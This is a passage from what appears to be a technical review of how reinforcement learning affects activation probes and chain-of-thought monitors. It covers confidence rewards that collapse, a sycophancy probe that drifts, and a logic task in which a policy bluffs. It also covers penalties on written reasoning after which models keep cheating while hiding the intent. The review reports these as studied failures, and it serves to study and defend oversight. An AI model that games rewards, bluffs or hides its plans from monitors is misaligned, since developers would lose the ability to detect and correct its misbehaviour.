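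Confidence and concept probes differ in ways that limit the comparison. A probe is trained on labelled examples to detect a particular property, such as falsehood. Confidence needs no labels, and it can be as high for an error as for a truth. It also depends only on the output probabilities, so if the activations rotate and the next layers compensate, confidence on every text stays the same, while a probe's score can change. A policy therefore cannot raise a live confidence score through the hidden changes that make a live probe risky. A KL penalty also restrains confidence more directly than it restrains a probe's score, because the penalty and confidence both depend on output probabilities.

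A policy gradient affects confidence more directly than it affects most probe readings. Rewarding a confident answer raises the probabilities of its tokens, which usually makes the network more confident in that answer next time. For a concept probe, this feedback is strong only if the probe's direction also influences the output. The stability of live self-certainty is therefore weak evidence that a live lie detector would be stable.

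In a second comparison, Zhao and colleagues put live self-certainty into the loss, so that training could increase it by differentiating through the score. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, whereas policy-gradient training with the same score was reliable. Removing the direct term can therefore make a large difference, although Zhao and colleagues removed it through their choice of algorithm, not with a stop-gradient.

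The live scorer also failed in some of the paper's own experiments. With the original settings, the behaviour of a model with 7 billion weights collapsed at the start of training. Even before the first update, this model tended to solve the given problem and then begin an unrelated one, and training made this worse. This behaviour closely resembles the exploit against the frozen scorer. A simpler system prompt, a lower learning rate and more answers per problem stabilized training.

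### Live confidence over longer runs

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that live confidence mostly delays the failure. The team, which included two members of the earlier one, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on programming problems, using four live measures of confidence as rewards. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy peaked at 15.2% around step 50 and fell to 9.3% by step 200. The answers shrank from about 7,350 tokens to fewer than 650, because the policy was more certain when it reasoned less. In a control run that rewarded programs for passing tests, accuracy reached 15.4% at step 100 and answers stayed above 5,000 tokens.

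The earlier project had also trained a model on code with live self-certainty, but only for 50 steps and 3,200 problems. Jin and colleagues, who used 64 problems per step, had also gone through 3,200 problems when their accuracy peaked. Runs of that length would therefore have ended before the decline.

By step 105, the policy had become more confident in both its correct and incorrect programs, so confidence distinguished them less well than it did in the control run. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite on mathematics, where confidence best distinguished right from wrong answers in the policy trained on self-certainty. The difference could come from the task, the model or the length of training.

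The damage was also hard to undo. Jin and colleagues took policies trained on self-certainty and trained them for 40 more steps with real tests as the reward. Starting from the step-50 checkpoint, accuracy reached 15.1%, about the same as when training used tests from the beginning, but starting from step 105 it reached only 12.0%. A KL penalty slowed the decline, but accuracy still fell from a peak of 15.0% to 13.0% by step 80.

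He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall outside code. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, they compared several rewards that a model computes from its own confidence or from agreement among its answers. They explain the pattern by showing that such rewards strengthen the preferences a model already has. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, rewarding the majority pushes the first towards 100%. Accuracy then rises if that answer is right and falls towards zero if it is wrong. The gains therefore last only while the model's confidence matches its correctness.

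He and colleagues conclude that the timing of the collapse depends more on the starting model than on the training settings. Jin and colleagues found that settings matter too, since self-certainty collapsed faster with 16 rollouts per problem than with 8 or 12. He and colleagues also found that small training sets prevent collapse, but Jin and colleagues saw only a slower decline when they trained on 279 problems.

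In *Know When to Explore*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) rewarded or penalized confidence depending on how hard a mathematics problem was for the policy. The policy gamed the confidence score in early runs, even though the reward also included a checker, so they rescaled the score to between 0 and 1 within each group of answers. Rescaling prevents extreme values from dominating the reward, but it does not make confidence a better sign of correctness.

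These studies weaken the case for a live scorer, but in the one direct comparison, the frozen scorer failed first. Jin and colleagues compared live confidence with real tests rather than a frozen copy, so they do not show that a frozen scorer would have lasted longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest updating the scorer periodically, which would make it a refreshed reader. But Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded their probe every round, and their policy's accuracy still collapsed within 100 steps.

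The reward's other terms may matter more than how often the reader changes. Prasad and colleagues gave overlong passages −0.2 and required each passage to address the flagged claim, so appending an easy problem would have reduced the reward. The policy that exploited the frozen scorer was rewarded only for self-certainty, with no penalty for extra text. This difference could explain why one frozen reader kept working for 360 updates while the other failed after about 100, although the projects also used different models, tasks and batch sizes. A direct test would train the same policy with the same probe and gates, once with a frozen reader and once with a live one, and continue both runs well past the point where real improvement stops.

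## Comparing networks on identical text

A developer can split a change in probe score into its text-driven and weight-driven parts with one training run and a saved copy of the original weights, whereas comparing a live reader with a frozen one takes two runs. The developer feeds the same prompt and answer to the original and trained networks, without generating any new text, and applies the same probe to both. Any difference between the scores is then weight-driven.

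The average difference in probe scores does not show how much worse the probe works. Suppose a lie detector gives true sentences about Marie Curie an average score of 1 and false ones an average of 4, and flags any sentence that scores above 2.5. After training, the averages on the same sentences might be −1 and 2. They are still 3 apart, but the detector now misses most of the false sentences. Lowering the threshold would fix this. If the averages were instead 2.4 and 2.6, no threshold would help much.

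If the original probe fails on the trained network, the developer can fit a new one. If the new probe works, the network still represents the difference between true and false sentences, but in another direction. If it also fails, a probe of that kind can no longer detect the difference. The full test therefore needs labelled true and false sentences as well as the policy's own answers.

### A sycophancy direction read by two networks

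A second Stanford course project, from 2026, used this test to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The student trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions with two answer choices. In every prompt, the user claimed to be pretty sure of the wrong answer. The model had to explain its reasoning briefly and then choose.

The probe was a single direction at layer 20 of 28. To find it, the student ran the model with instructions either to please the user or to put accuracy first, and took the difference between the average activations in the two cases. A response's score is the position of its average activation along this direction. To check that the direction influences what the model writes, the student added twice the vector to the activations during writing, which raised a language-model judge's sycophancy rating from 4 to 90 out of 100.

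The student trained with GRPO for 200 steps and compared three rewards. The first gave 1 point for a correct answer. The second also subtracted a text judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how far the response deferred to the user's belief. The third subtracted the direction's score as well, measured in standard deviations from the original model's average. The program switched off the LoRA matrices before computing this score, so it came from a frozen reader.

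The table shows how each average over 200 held-out prompts changed from the original model's. The judge's ratings range from 0 to 100.

| Reward | Judge's rating | Direction's score, read by the original network | Direction's score, read by the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | −3.0 | Not reported | −0.06 |
| Correctness and judge, first run | −4.4 | +0.32 | +0.29 |
| Correctness and judge, second run | −7.5 | Not reported | +0.22 |
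| Correctness, judge and direction | −1.7 | −2.01 | −2.76 |

When only the judge was added to the reward, the policy learned to write responses that the judge rated as less deferential but that scored higher along the sycophancy direction. Both networks gave these responses nearly the same score along the direction, so the rise came from the change in the text. The rise was small, about 0.13 of the standard deviation across the original model's responses, but it appeared in both runs.

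Adding the direction to the reward had a much larger effect. The score on the direction fell by 2.76 when the trained network processed the new responses, and by 2.01 when the original network processed the same responses. The change in text therefore accounted for 2.01 of the drop, or about 73%, and the change in weights accounted for the remaining 0.75. The judge's rating hardly moved, and its small fall could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.38$). Training had led the policy to produce text that scored low on the direction without making it noticeably less deferential.

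### Movement that earned no reward

The 0.75 of the drop that came from weight changes matters more for whether stop-gradient protects the policy's representations. With a frozen reader, this part of the drop earned the policy no reward, but the trained network's activations still moved in the direction that makes sycophancy harder to detect.

Shared weights are a likely explanation, although the student did not test it. The direction promotes deferential text, so training against such text should also weaken the activation that produces it, as in the two-token policy with $v = 1$.

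Any other grader that gave each text the same score as the probe did would have produced the same updates, and so the same drift. Even a person who had never seen an activation could have caused the same 0.75 by giving those scores.

The drop of 0.75 is about a third of a standard deviation. Suppose a monitor flagged the highest-scoring 5% of responses before training. If the scores follow a normal distribution and all fall by 0.75, the monitor would flag only about 2.4% of the same responses when it reads the trained network. A new threshold would fix this. The project reported only average scores and fitted no new probe, so it is unknown whether the direction also became worse at separating sycophantic responses from honest ones.

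The reward's scale gave the direction more influence than the judge's rating or correctness. Lowering the direction's score by one standard deviation earned 1 point, as much as a correct answer or a drop in the judge's rating from 100 to 0. On the held-out prompts, the change in the frozen reader's score was worth about 0.9 points, compared with 0.017 for the change in the judge's rating and 0.005 for correctness. With a smaller weight on the direction, the judge's rating might have improved more and the activations might have drifted less. The student suggests trying several ratios.

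The project trained only one policy with this reward and studied one trait in one model. It gives no margin of error for the 0.75. For the run that rewarded only correctness, it reports a total change of −0.06 but no same-text comparison, so changes from the text and from the weights could have cancelled each other out. The results therefore don't show how much of the 0.75 would have occurred without the direction in the reward.

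### Drift when no probe is in the reward

Other projects measured how far activations move under ordinary rewards, using different models and concepts. One of the largest changes appeared in Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task, where a model reads facts and rules and decides whether a goal follows from them. Training rewarded the answer "derivable" without requiring a proof. In ten runs from the same starting model, the policy came to give this answer almost every time, even when it was false.

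Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to predict the correct answer from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The probe was 99% accurate on the original model. Every checkpoint processes the same prompt, so any change in the probe's accuracy must come from changes in the weights.

| Outcome of training | Old probe's accuracy, with its original threshold | Old probe's AUROC | New probe's accuracy |
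|---|---|---|---|
| Policy bluffs | 51–73% | 0.92–0.99 | 97.5–98.8% |
| Policy stays or becomes honest again | 91–99.6% | 0.99–1.00 | 97.5–99.6% |

In the bluffing runs, the old probe's accuracy fell towards the 50% expected from guessing, but the probe still ranked most of the examples correctly. Average scores for goals that don't follow from the rules had risen past the threshold of 0, to between 2 and 13, while goals that do follow averaged between 22 and 27. Two layers earlier, the ranking was nearly perfect in every bluffing run.

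With the old threshold, the probe classified 55% to 98% of the goals that don't follow as derivable in the bluffing runs, as the policy did. A developer who used the probe to find out what the policy believed would have mistaken most bluffs for honest errors. The new probes show that the network still distinguished the two kinds of goal, but fitting them required correct labels. These are easy to produce for logic puzzles and much harder to get for many questions on which a developer would want a lie detector.

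The honest runs used the same algorithm on the same task, and the old probe still worked on them. How far the activations moved therefore depended strongly on what the reward trained the policy to output. When training made "derivable" more likely on every prompt, it apparently also strengthened the activations that lead to that answer, even on prompts where the answer is wrong.

A probe can also become less accurate when its concept has little to do with the reward. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) examines public checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight model that its developers had trained on programming problems with GRPO. Each test prompt contained a list of names and their tasks, some distracting words, and a question about which task belonged to one of the names. A probe fitted to the original model identified the task from the activations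 86% of the time on that model, but only 71% of the time on the trained model. A new probe fitted to the trained model reached 79%.

A new probe recovered about half of the loss. The other half may have occurred because the model kept less of the information, which would fit with its answers also becoming less accurate. But Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that their comparison does not distinguish lost information from information that has moved.

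Reinforcement learning barely changed the activations of some models. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) applied probes for harmful requests to four checkpoints trained only with reinforcement learning. On the same prompts, their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to those of the original models, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left this preliminary run out of the main results because models that have barely changed can't be used to test whether probes still work after larger changes.

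### Similar geometry does not guarantee a working probe

Broader measurements also suggest that reinforcement learning changes activations little, but many of them cannot detect the kind of change that makes a probe fail. *PRISM* (2026) compared three models' activations on encyclopedia articles, web text and mathematics problems before and after reinforcement learning. It used CKA, which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another, with 1 meaning the same arrangement. CKA was above 0.998 for every model on every kind of text, even though the training had considerably improved the models' reasoning.

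CKA ignores rotations. The 90-degree turn that made the probe fail in the earlier two-dimensional example would leave CKA at 1, so a high value doesn't show that an old probe still works. In two of the models, *PRISM* also measured the weights and found that reinforcement learning had changed them by only about 0.03% of their overall size. This makes a large rotation unlikely in those models, though it does not rule out a small shift along one probe's direction.

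*RL's Razor* (2025) used a related measure on Wikipedia paragraphs and found a similarity of 0.94 to the original model after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, changed the geometry of the representations more. The paragraphs were unrelated to the training task, so this comparison may not detect drift on the texts that were rewarded.

A probe does not necessarily fail when its concept's direction changes. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small Qwen model with a public checkpoint trained with GRPO. The direction that separated reasoning problems from factual questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 between the two models, or an angle of about 63 degrees. A new probe still separated the two kinds of question perfectly.

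This does not show that the old probe failed, because Nabi reports only probes fitted separately to each model. A 63-degree rotation reduces the distance between two groups along the old direction to 45% of what it was. If the groups were six standard deviations apart and their spread stays the same, they end up 2.7 apart, and the old probe's AUROC is still about 0.97. Tsatsos tested models after distillation, which is fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction between safe and harmful requests had turned by 30 to 35 degrees, but the old probes' AUROC changed by only about 0.01.

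A classifier that used only the words in Nabi's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.99, so perfect separation is easy to achieve on them. Nabi also did not train the checkpoint, and part of the rotation may come from other differences between the two models.

### Where the activations move most

These measurements differ so much partly because the probes read different positions and layers. *Represented but misread* (2026) tracked probes for a text's authorship through post-training, the stages that turn a basic language model into an assistant. Probes on the text's tokens changed little. At the position where the model forms its answer, probes trained before post-training transferred only partially. In four of six model families, even newly trained probes worked less well there on at least one collection of texts. Post-training usually includes more than reinforcement learning, so this result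 does not isolate the effect of rewards.

Even so, the *PRISM* result fits the other findings. The probes in the logic and name-matching tasks read the last token before the answer, where the network is already preparing its output. *PRISM* averaged activations over whole texts, so even a large change at one token would hardly affect its result.

Depth matters in a similar way. For *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO and tracked its activations at the last token of the prompt. They applied the same sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into separate features, to every checkpoint. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest change at layer 27 was more than four times the largest at layer 6. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) likewise found that the similarity between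 a model before and after GRPO declined smoothly with depth.

In the study by Du and colleagues, the features that became stronger mostly concerned formatting, such as the start of a new reasoning step. Some that became weaker represented the problem's objects and units. Later layers drift most, so a probe in an early layer might be safer, but only if that layer already represents the concept. A model probably represents an intention to deceive in later layers than it represents a name, so a lie detector may have to read those later layers.

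Drift can also begin early. In the same study, about 86% of the total strengthening of features occurred within the first 50 training steps. A developer who waits until the end of a run to compare the networks could miss when the probe became unreliable. Later checks are still necessary, because Ravulapalli and Chadha's old probe kept losing accuracy throughout training.

### Whether a probe in the reward adds drift

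Two further findings seem to conflict. In a 2025 stress test of probes, about 30% of the evasion a model learned remained on identical text, but *The Obfuscation Atlas* found about as much drift with a probe penalty as without one.

The 30% figure compares the weight-driven part of the change with the total change in one kind of training, while *The Obfuscation Atlas* compares drift under two different rewards. Some of the 30% might have occurred under any reward that changed the policy's behaviour as much. The logic task shows that an ordinary reward can shift a probe's scores enough to make its threshold useless.

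The weight-driven share of the drop also depends on how much the text changes. In the sycophancy project it was 27%, close to the stress test's figure. But if the text-driven drop had been 1.0 instead of 2.01, the same weight-driven drop of 0.75 would have been 43% of the total. The similar percentages are therefore weak evidence of a general rule.

Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from how strongly the probe influences the reward. If the task reward already causes most of the change in what the policy writes, a modest probe penalty may add little drift. In the sycophancy project, the direction's score outweighed the other reward terms, so it largely determined which responses training favoured. A stress test also applies more pressure than ordinary training because it is meant to provoke evasion. The extra drift should be smaller if the policy can earn the reward honestly,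 because it can then stop changing once it has learned to behave well.

Equal amounts of drift can have different consequences. Suppose a task reward raises a lie detector's score by 0.5 on some false sentences and lowers it by 0.5 on others, while a probe penalty lowers it by 0.5 on all of them. The average size of the change is the same, but only the penalty consistently makes the detector less likely to flag false sentences. Wong and colleagues found a one-sided fall of this kind on identical text with a probe penalty. To find out whether a probe reward does extra harm, a developer should therefore compare both the size and the direction of the drift with those from a run on the task reward alone.

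## Evidence from penalties on written reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor these steps, as they would use a probe, to catch a model that plans to cheat. AI companies have also let the reward depend on the written reasoning, sometimes by accident, in much larger training runs than any of the probe experiments. A judge, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and lowers the reward if it finds something bad. This penalty changes the reasoning even though no gradient passes from the judge's verdict into the policy, just as none passes through a detached probe.

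The comparison has a limit. If $c$ is the reasoning and $a$ the answer that follows it, the log-probability of a rollout is

$$\log \pi_\theta(c, a \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c)$$

The policy samples the tokens of the reasoning $c$, so the indirect term can raise or lower their probability. Activations have no such probability unless the model samples them. A penalty on the reasoning is therefore mainly evidence about how reward changes the text the policy chooses. A closer parallel to changes in activations caused by weight updates is a penalty on the answer that alters reasoning the judge never reads.

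### When the judge reads the reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally penalized the model's reasoning for shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task, such as writing a program that handles only the test cases. They give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize its models' written reasoning.

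*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of cheats that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who tracked only the wording would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

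The three figures measure different things. If the 26% reflects the number of cheats, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned cheats rose from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The wording fell by 61%, much more than the mentioned cheats did, so the policy probably also used fewer such words in reasoning that still revealed the cheat, or in honest rollouts. A careful reader of the reasoning would still have found most of the cheats.

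Before the penalty had any effect, the policy already left one cheat in nine unmentioned, so it did not have to discover how to do this. Training multiplied the odds that a cheat went unmentioned by about 4.5. Under the exponential formula for a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.2$, a reward difference of 0.3 would be enough to produce that increase.

Google also had a comparable run in which the judge could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline. This comparison covers only the wording of the reasoning, so the rise in cheating itself could still come from the task reward, which favours successful cheats in any run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements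 would separate these causes.

Baker and colleagues (2025) had earlier produced the effect deliberately. They trained an OpenAI reasoning model on programming tasks and lowered its reward when a language-model judge found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour. After more training, the model still cheated often, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

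These results provide little evidence about the activations. A model that stops writing about its plan to cheat may still represent the plan internally just as clearly, in which case a probe could still detect it. A model can leave more of a plan unwritten if it is better at solving problems without writing its steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that this ability improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. Developers would then depend more on activations, so they would lose more if training made those unreadable too.

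### How weak a penalty can be

During the training of released models, OpenAI also accidentally let some graders read the reasoning as well as the answer in the rollouts they scored. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts. The company found no measurable effect of this access on the grader's scores, and OpenAI's measure of how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour stayed fairly constant over the affected training.

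Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion. Its author estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements that an average would miss. For example, a model's reasoning might mention a goal of gaining power in one of every 1,000 affected rollouts, and the grader might lower the reward only then. The penalty would apply to 15 rollouts in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The average would not change, but the model might still learn to leave the goal out. The author thinks this is plausible but unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%.

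How much a weak penalty changes the reasoning depends on the length of the run. If the grader's access to the reasoning contributes one ten-thousandth of the reward's standard deviation, the review estimates that $N$ rollouts change the reasoning about as much as $N/10{,}000$ rollouts in which the reasoning determines the whole reward. This follows from the policy gradient when steps are small, because each advantage contributes to the update in proportion to its size. The review supposes a run of ten trillion tokens, of which the penalty affects at most 0.015%, or 1.5 billion tokens. That may exceed the whole training run in almost any published experiment on the subject.

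OpenAI also tested directly how much of this training it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI examined did not change. Redwood Research finds this evidence convincing for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounds. The result may not hold for a rare admission, which could disappear at a different rate.

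The same arithmetic applies to a live probe with a small weight in the reward. If the probe contributes a thousandth of the reward's standard deviation, its score has as much influence over ten million rollouts as it would over 10,000 rollouts if it were the entire reward. A low weight is therefore poor protection in a very long run, unless the KL penalty or an honest source of reward restrains the policy. Checks on the probe's average accuracy could also miss the loss of one rare concept.

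According to Redwood Research, Anthropic accidentally exposed the written reasoning to the reward in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In its earlier criticism of Anthropic, Redwood Research noted that the company's risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning. The same mistake would be more serious for a developer whose safety argument depended on monitoring that reasoning.

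### Spillover from the answer

Keeping the reasoning away from the judge removes only the most direct pressure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that rewarding answers for looking good can still affect the reasoning before them, because the same weights usually produce both. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) uses the name "feedback spillover", from Marks and colleagues, and distinguishes two mechanisms. Each corresponds to one part of the policy gradient. If the advantage $A(a)$ depends only on the answer, the average update is proportional to

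$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[A(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\right]}_{\text{trains the reasoning tokens}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[A(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c)\right]}_{\text{trains the answer tokens}}$$

The first part causes conditional spillover. Suppose half of all rollouts mention a cheat in the reasoning. The answer mentions the cheat 80% of the time after such reasoning and 20% of the time otherwise. The judge reads only the answer and subtracts 1 for a mention. The average reward is −0.8 when the reasoning mentions the cheat and −0.2 when it doesn't. The overall mean is −0.5, so the average advantages are −0.3 and +0.3. The update therefore makes the reasoning mention the cheat less often, even if every rollout contains the same cheat.

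The second part is meant to change the answers, but it causes parametric spillover because its gradient changes weights that also produce the reasoning. A policy that learns not to mention cheating in its answers may therefore stop mentioning it in its reasoning too, even when the two are unrelated within a rollout.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) tested this with judges that could not see the reasoning, and training against them still made the reasoning less revealing. To counter parametric spillover, the paper used separate models to write the reasoning and the answer, so that training the answer could not change the weights behind the reasoning. To counter conditional spillover, it applied the penalty only to the answer tokens, while the task reward still trained the whole rollout. These remedies gave a better combination of task performance and monitorable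 reasoning than ordinary training did.

Neither remedy covers both mechanisms by itself. With two models, a penalty that still trains the reasoning model would give open reasoning the same advantage of −0.3 as before. With one model, a penalty limited to the answer's tokens still changes weights that the reasoning also uses. This limit also means that if the policy decides in its reasoning to cheat and only carries out the decision in its answer, the penalty no longer directly discourages the decision.

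Both remedies change the update, whereas adding a stop-gradient to a probe's score in a policy gradient does not. Limiting the penalty to the answer's tokens removes a term that the algorithm would otherwise compute. Using separate models is more like freezing every layer up to the probe, because in both cases the reward cannot change the weights that produce what the monitor reads.

Spillover can also reach tasks outside training. Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that models that had learned to cheat without revealing it in their reasoning did the same in unseen settings where cheating was possible, even when the penalty applied only to their final actions. Testing only on the training tasks would therefore underestimate how widely the reasoning had changed.

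By contrast, mentions stayed roughly constant in Google's comparison run, which suggests that spillover was weak there if the run still penalized shortcuts visible in the answer. The strength of spillover probably depends on how closely the answers resemble the reasoning. A prose explanation of a solution shares more vocabulary with the reasoning than a bare program does.

### From reasoning to activations

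The formula for a probe's score on fixed text also describes parametric spillover if the score is replaced with the log-probability of a fixed piece of reasoning. The spillover experiments show that such side effects can become large in real language models, so it is unsafe to assume they are negligible for probes.

However, the gradients probably overlap more for reasoning than for most probes. The policy produces its reasoning and its answers with the same output matrix, so an update to that matrix can make a word rarer in both without damaging a probe. The same-text comparison in the sycophancy project is therefore stronger evidence about activations.

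Probes can show a similar effect to conditional spillover, but it comes from changes in the text. If the reward favours answers that tend to follow a certain kind of reasoning, a probe applied to that reasoning will give different average scores, even if the weights are unchanged and the probe is not part of the reward.

Written reasoning and activations differ most in what a developer can recover after training. Once the policy leaves a plan out of its reasoning, even a better judge cannot find the plan there. Activations may still contain the information when the old probe fails, as in the logic task of Bottman and Oblomkov. Fitting a new probe to recover it requires reliable labels, though, which reading the reasoning does not.

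Further training can restore some of the information that the reasoning has lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) adds a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It measures this with mutual information, the average amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. For instance, if an output has a probability of 0.5 without the reasoning and 0.9 with it, that case contributes $\log(0.9/0.5)$, about 0.59. The reward requires no labels or monitor, so the policy does not train against the monitor that later checks it.

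The method made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning earlier training had damaged: one trained to compress its reasoning, one trained against a monitor, and one fine-tuned on synthetic documents. It also helped probes predict unsafe responses in models whose reasoning was undamaged. So a reward that does not depend on the probe can improve the probe's predictions as well as harm them. Part of this improvement may come from changes in the text, because more informative reasoning gives a probe more evidence.
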